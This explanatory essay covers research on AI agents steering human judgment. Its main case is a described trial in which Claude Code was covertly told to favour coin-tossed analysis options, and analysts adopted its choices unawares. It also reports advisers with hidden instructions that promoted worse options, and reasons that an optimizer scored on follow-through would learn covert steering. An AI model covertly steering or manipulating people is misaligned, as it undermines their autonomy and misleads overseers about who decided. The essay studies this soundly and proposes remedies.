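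Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts work with an agent, the agent calculates and advises while the expert makes the important choices. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by using a coin toss to decide what the agent would advise.

### A coin toss behind the advice

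Fifty analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code. All practiced causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate what effect something had. Their client was an invented farming cooperative with an advice service that about 40 percent of its members had joined. The board was deciding whether to expand the service or close it, and would expand it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent.

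The analysts had to make four decisions before they could estimate anything, and each decision had two defensible options. The table uses figures from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | Options | Analysts who took the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
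| How to compare farms | Changes after farms joined, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Whose results to estimate | Farms that joined, or all members | 81% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or with larger farms counting for more | 90% |

For each analyst, a virtual coin toss chose which option the agent would favor on each decision, and a fifth toss set its preference on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to state its preference when the analysis reached the relevant decision and to make the best honest case for it. They prohibited it from lying, inventing data or hiding unfavorable results, and allowed it to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's preferences were set in advance.

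On the four analytical decisions, the analysts matched the agent's preference 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. The 86 percent includes choices they would have made anyway, so Herdağdelen and colleagues also calculated how much more often analysts picked an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 83). This means that the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined roughly 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and about half of those choices matched the agent's preference by chance, which brings the total to 86.

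Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from being swayed by the agent. In the 38 cases where the analyst stated a preference first, analysts switched sides 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 percent of the time when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. When the agent argued for changing two of its decisions, the analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

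The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts recommended expanding the service 54 percent of the time when the agent favored expansion and 36 percent when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier decisions had largely determined the answer by then. Each of those decisions could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 percent. Among analysts who recommended either expanding or closing the service, the four coin tosses alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

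### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Without access to the conversation, they then explained why they had chosen each option over the other. Seventy-seven percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15 percent mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation as those who had resisted at least once, averaging 71 and 73 out of 100.

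These answers don't prove that the analysts were mistaken about their own reasoning. They were asked why they had chosen an option, and someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally repeat it without naming its source. Nearly half did not rate the recommendation as more their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager who read their explanations would have been unlikely to notice how much the agent had influenced the result.

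People misjudged what influenced them long before they had AI advisers. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices affected the agents' judgments as much as the students'. The students admitted the influence, but most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

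### What the trial can't show

Herdağdelen and colleagues told the agent to take a side, which ordinary agents don't do as deliberately. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the study used only one task, with synthetic data, and that the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third of them had at most two years of professional experience in data analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started.

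An ordinary agent isn't neutral either. When the researchers assigned it no preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. But it may argue for them less insistently than the agent in the trial did, so the 86 percent figure probably overstates how far analysts would follow it.

Deferring to the agent may also have been reasonable. Reviewers who didn't know who had used AI found serious errors in the work of three of the 50 analysts who used the agent, and in that of six of the 11 who chose to work without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without AI. The 11 chose their own group, though, and may have been weaker analysts. People can also easily trust an agent too much on questions of judgment because it is so often right about code.

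Expertise doesn't seem to have helped much. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern among 20 professionals who did a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less of the test.

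The two results are compatible. Expertise helps people catch an invalid solution, but neither option in Anthropic's trial was wrong, so the experts had no mistake to find. Participants also had to pass a test of causal inference to enter the trial, so their expertise varied less.

### When a steered decision feels self-chosen

Suppose an AI agent steers a couple toward a budget the agent drew up, and they believe they chose it themselves. They may follow it as well as one they had really chosen, even though their judgment did little to shape it. Whether they are better off depends on why choosing helps people.

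| Why deciding may help | What the benefit depends on | What happens if an agent steers the couple |
|---|---|---|
| They know their own lives | Their knowledge affects the plan | Lost, unless the agent asks or guesses correctly |
| They are motivated to follow the plan | They endorse the reasons for it | May survive |
| Each trusts the other to keep to it | Each believes the other has agreed | May survive |
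| They feel respected | They think they had a fair hearing | Survives until they learn otherwise |
| They get better at deciding | They compare options and learn from the results | Mostly lost |
| They have a right to decide | They had a real opportunity to decide | Depends on how the agent steered them |

The last row is the hardest to judge. A friend who changes someone's mind with an honest argument doesn't violate their right to decide. The agent in the trial also argued honestly, but a coin toss had determined which option it favored, and it didn't disclose that. A budgeting agent whose owner earns a commission on one savings account would be in much the same position.

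Follow-through could survive because, in self-determination theory, it depends on whether people endorse the reasons for a plan, not on who thought of them. The earlier household example gives an uncomfortable result if that is right. Suppose that after an evening's discussion, which costs 3, the agent has steered the couple to its budget, worth 100, and they follow 70 percent of it, as they did with their own:

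100 × 0.7 − 3 = 67

That beats the 53 they got from their own budget and the 50 they got from the imposed one. An optimizer scored only on this formula would therefore learn to steer people without their noticing.

The calculation assumes that the agent's budget is better for the couple. If it is worth only 70 because it cuts their Friday dinners, steering them yields 70 × 0.7 − 3 = 46, which is worse than leaving them to write their own. If they resent an imposed budget, they may complain or ignore parts of it, and the bank then learns that something is wrong. They are more likely to blame themselves for not keeping to a bad budget if they think it was their own idea.

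People can feel well served by advice that makes their choices worse. In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 233 people rated their options in financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. This made people up to 38 percentage points more likely to prefer a worse option in financial decisions and up to 20 points more likely in emotional ones, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Between 76 and 87 percent of participants still called these advisers helpful.

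Satisfaction was just as poor a guide to outcomes when AI agents acted for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and let AI agents trade their belongings with one another. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with a weaker agent got worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with a stronger one. Of the 28 people who used both agents in different rounds, 11 preferred the round with the weaker one.

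None of these experiments measured whether people followed through on a plan that an AI system suggested. The farming cooperative was invented, so nobody had to carry out the analysts' recommendations, and a sale leaves nothing to follow through on once the goods change hands. The closest evidence comes from research without AI. Asian American children worked hardest on puzzles they believed their mothers had chosen, which suggests that people can commit to a choice someone else made. But asthma patients who had helped choose their treatment lost most of their lead in adherence by the second year. Those patients had a real part in the decision, so a mere feeling of authorship might fade at least as quickly.

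Researchers could test this with the same coin toss. An agent would recommend one of two budgets that were equally good on paper. Half of the couples would hear the recommendation before giving their own view, and the rest would hear it afterward. Researchers would then use the couples' bank records over the next year to check whether those who had merely gone along kept to their budgets as well as those who had thought the choice through.

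### Explanations that give only one side

An agent should explain its advice if endorsing the reasons for a plan makes people follow it, but an explanation can also make people accept bad advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. It also cites evidence that people look less closely at a system's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion.

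In Anthropic's trial, Herdağdelen and colleagues attributed the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other, and the analysts seldom asked. On 39 percent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent stated a preference first on 77 percent of decisions, often before the analyst was likely to have a view. Its explanations probably helped the analysts understand the option they took, but did little to help them choose between the two.

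An explanation is more likely to strengthen autonomy if it covers each option and connects it to what the person cares about, as patient decision aids do. An explanation that presents the same facts as a polished case for one side can leave the person less able to choose.

People don't seem to insist on advice that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas. For example, a parent might have to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. If the parent's answers put family first, the advisers would be:

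- one that recommended family time because being present matters
- one that recommended family time because refusing now leaves room for a bigger offer later
- one that recommended the promotion because the money would help to care for the children.

The third adviser starts from the parent's values but reaches the opposite conclusion. Participants chose to ask this adviser 40 percent of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that shared their values and supported the decision those values favored. They may have wanted to hear a view they hadn't considered, which is encouraging for designers of agents that argue both sides.

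When participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks, their preferences shifted toward advisers that also recommended the decision their values favored, but no adviser was consistently the favorite. Twelve percent wanted none of the three to advise them, and 38 percent wanted none of the three to act on their behalf. This fits with other surveys, which have also found that people want the final say. But all the tasks were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred from the questionnaire which decision each person would favor. That inference could be wrong, since someone who puts family first might still want the promotion.

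### When many people ask the same agent

The coin tosses in Anthropic's trial pushed different analysts in different directions. Ordinary agents push people the same way, because copies of one model tend to have the same preferences. Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four decisions. Any two of them would then agree on all four about 6 percent of the time. If each instead followed the same agent's preferences 86 percent of the time, the chance of agreeing on one decision would be

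0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76

and the chance of agreeing on all four would be about 33 percent. A government that commissioned several independent reports could take their agreement for confirmation, when they had all relied on one model's judgment. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of a "false consensus" of this kind.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies of creative work in which AI improved the quality or novelty of each person's work but made different people's work more alike. They also draw on the idea of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm and society ends up worse off even though each decides more accurately. For example, if every employer uses the same hiring test, a qualified applicant who fails it may not find a job anywhere.

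Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno don't think convergence is inevitable. They suggest that varied prompts, personalized systems and models from different cultures could reduce it. One experiment suggests that telling an agent what its user believes may not be enough. When many research teams analyzed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy, the researchers' own attitudes to immigration were a major reason their results differed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two AI agents a similar anti-immigration belief, and each agent's average estimate hardly moved (from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations).

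That result has an advantage, since few people want a researcher's politics to determine the findings. Some of the differences among people working alone are also mistakes, as the analysts who didn't use AI showed. Convergence does more harm where people differ for good reasons. Two couples with the same income may need very different budgets, and an agent that gives both the same one will fail at least one of them.

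### Designs that leave people more of the decision

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for a person's view first, give the best argument for each option and make decision points visible. Their trial varied only which option the agent favored, so it didn't test these ideas. The table lists the likely drawbacks of five designs.

| Design | Cost in time | Risk to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
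| Ask for the person's view first | Perhaps a minute for a short note, but over half an hour for a full plan | People may hold on to a poor first idea |
| Present every option neutrally | More to read at each decision | People lose a recommendation that may be better than their own judgment |
| Let people set the aims and the agent handle the means | Little, once the aims are clear | The agent may settle questions of value that look technical |
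| Require approval at set points | An interruption each time | People may approve by reflex |
| Make decisions easy to reverse | Almost none until someone reverses one | A mistake lasts until someone notices it |

The trial offers some indirect evidence for asking people for their view first. The agent's preference shifted choices by 72 percentage points overall, but by 53 among analysts who had already taken a side. However, those analysts had volunteered their views and may have held them more firmly than people who give a view only because an agent asks. Asking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. The two groups' median times differed by 25 minutes, less than the 40 minutes one analyst spent preparing a plan that they then partly abandoned.

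Patient decision aids are a well-tested form of neutral menu, which lists options without recommending one, and they add little to the length of a consultation. When a question has a right answer, withholding the recommendation can reduce accuracy. If an agent is right 80 percent of the time and a person choosing from its menu is right 70 percent, the loss is 10 percentage points. Where both options are defensible, as in the trial, no accuracy is lost. Because people tend to think less of an adviser who recommends nothing, an agent could still end with a recommendation based on what matters to the person.

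**Aims and means.** People who use Claude Code already divide the work in roughly this way, according to Anthropic. The trial shows how this can go wrong. The way to weight farms determines whether a gain on a large estate counts for more than the same gain on a smallholding, but it looks like a technical detail. That is a question for the cooperative's board, just as villagers had to judge which landowners would share a well. An agent that consults people only when it is unsure might never raise the question, since it makes the same choice almost every time.

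**Approval points.** Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a Claude Code mode meant to keep users from approving actions by reflex. The user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts, so there are fewer interruptions and the main decisions are in one place. But the agent still writes the plan, and a user who sees only one plan is in much the same position as the analysts who heard only one side.

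Making decisions easy to reverse helps only if people watch what the agent does. The Decoder reports that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 9 percent of work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users, who more often approve each step in advance. Among developers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covers 87 percent of the actions in simple tasks but 67 percent in complex ones. Being able to reverse a decision is little help to someone who never noticed it, and the analysts had no reason to reconsider choices they thought were sound.

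An agent could make such choices easier to notice by showing what would have happened if the person had decided differently. Four decisions with two options each produce 16 analyses, and software can run them all quickly. If the advice service passed the board's threshold in all 16, the analyst could leave the details to the agent. If it passed in nine, the board would need to see which decisions made the difference and settle those itself. But an analyst who already wanted a particular answer could pick whichever version supported it.

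Some decisions may need a person's independent judgment even if that takes longer. Cornelißen reports that the researchers advise organizations to identify these decisions in advance and allow time for them, because a signature on a recommendation is no longer good evidence that the signer reached the conclusion independently. Cornelißen also suggests recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones the person checked. A couple could do something similar by writing down what they would hate to give up before they open the budgeting app.
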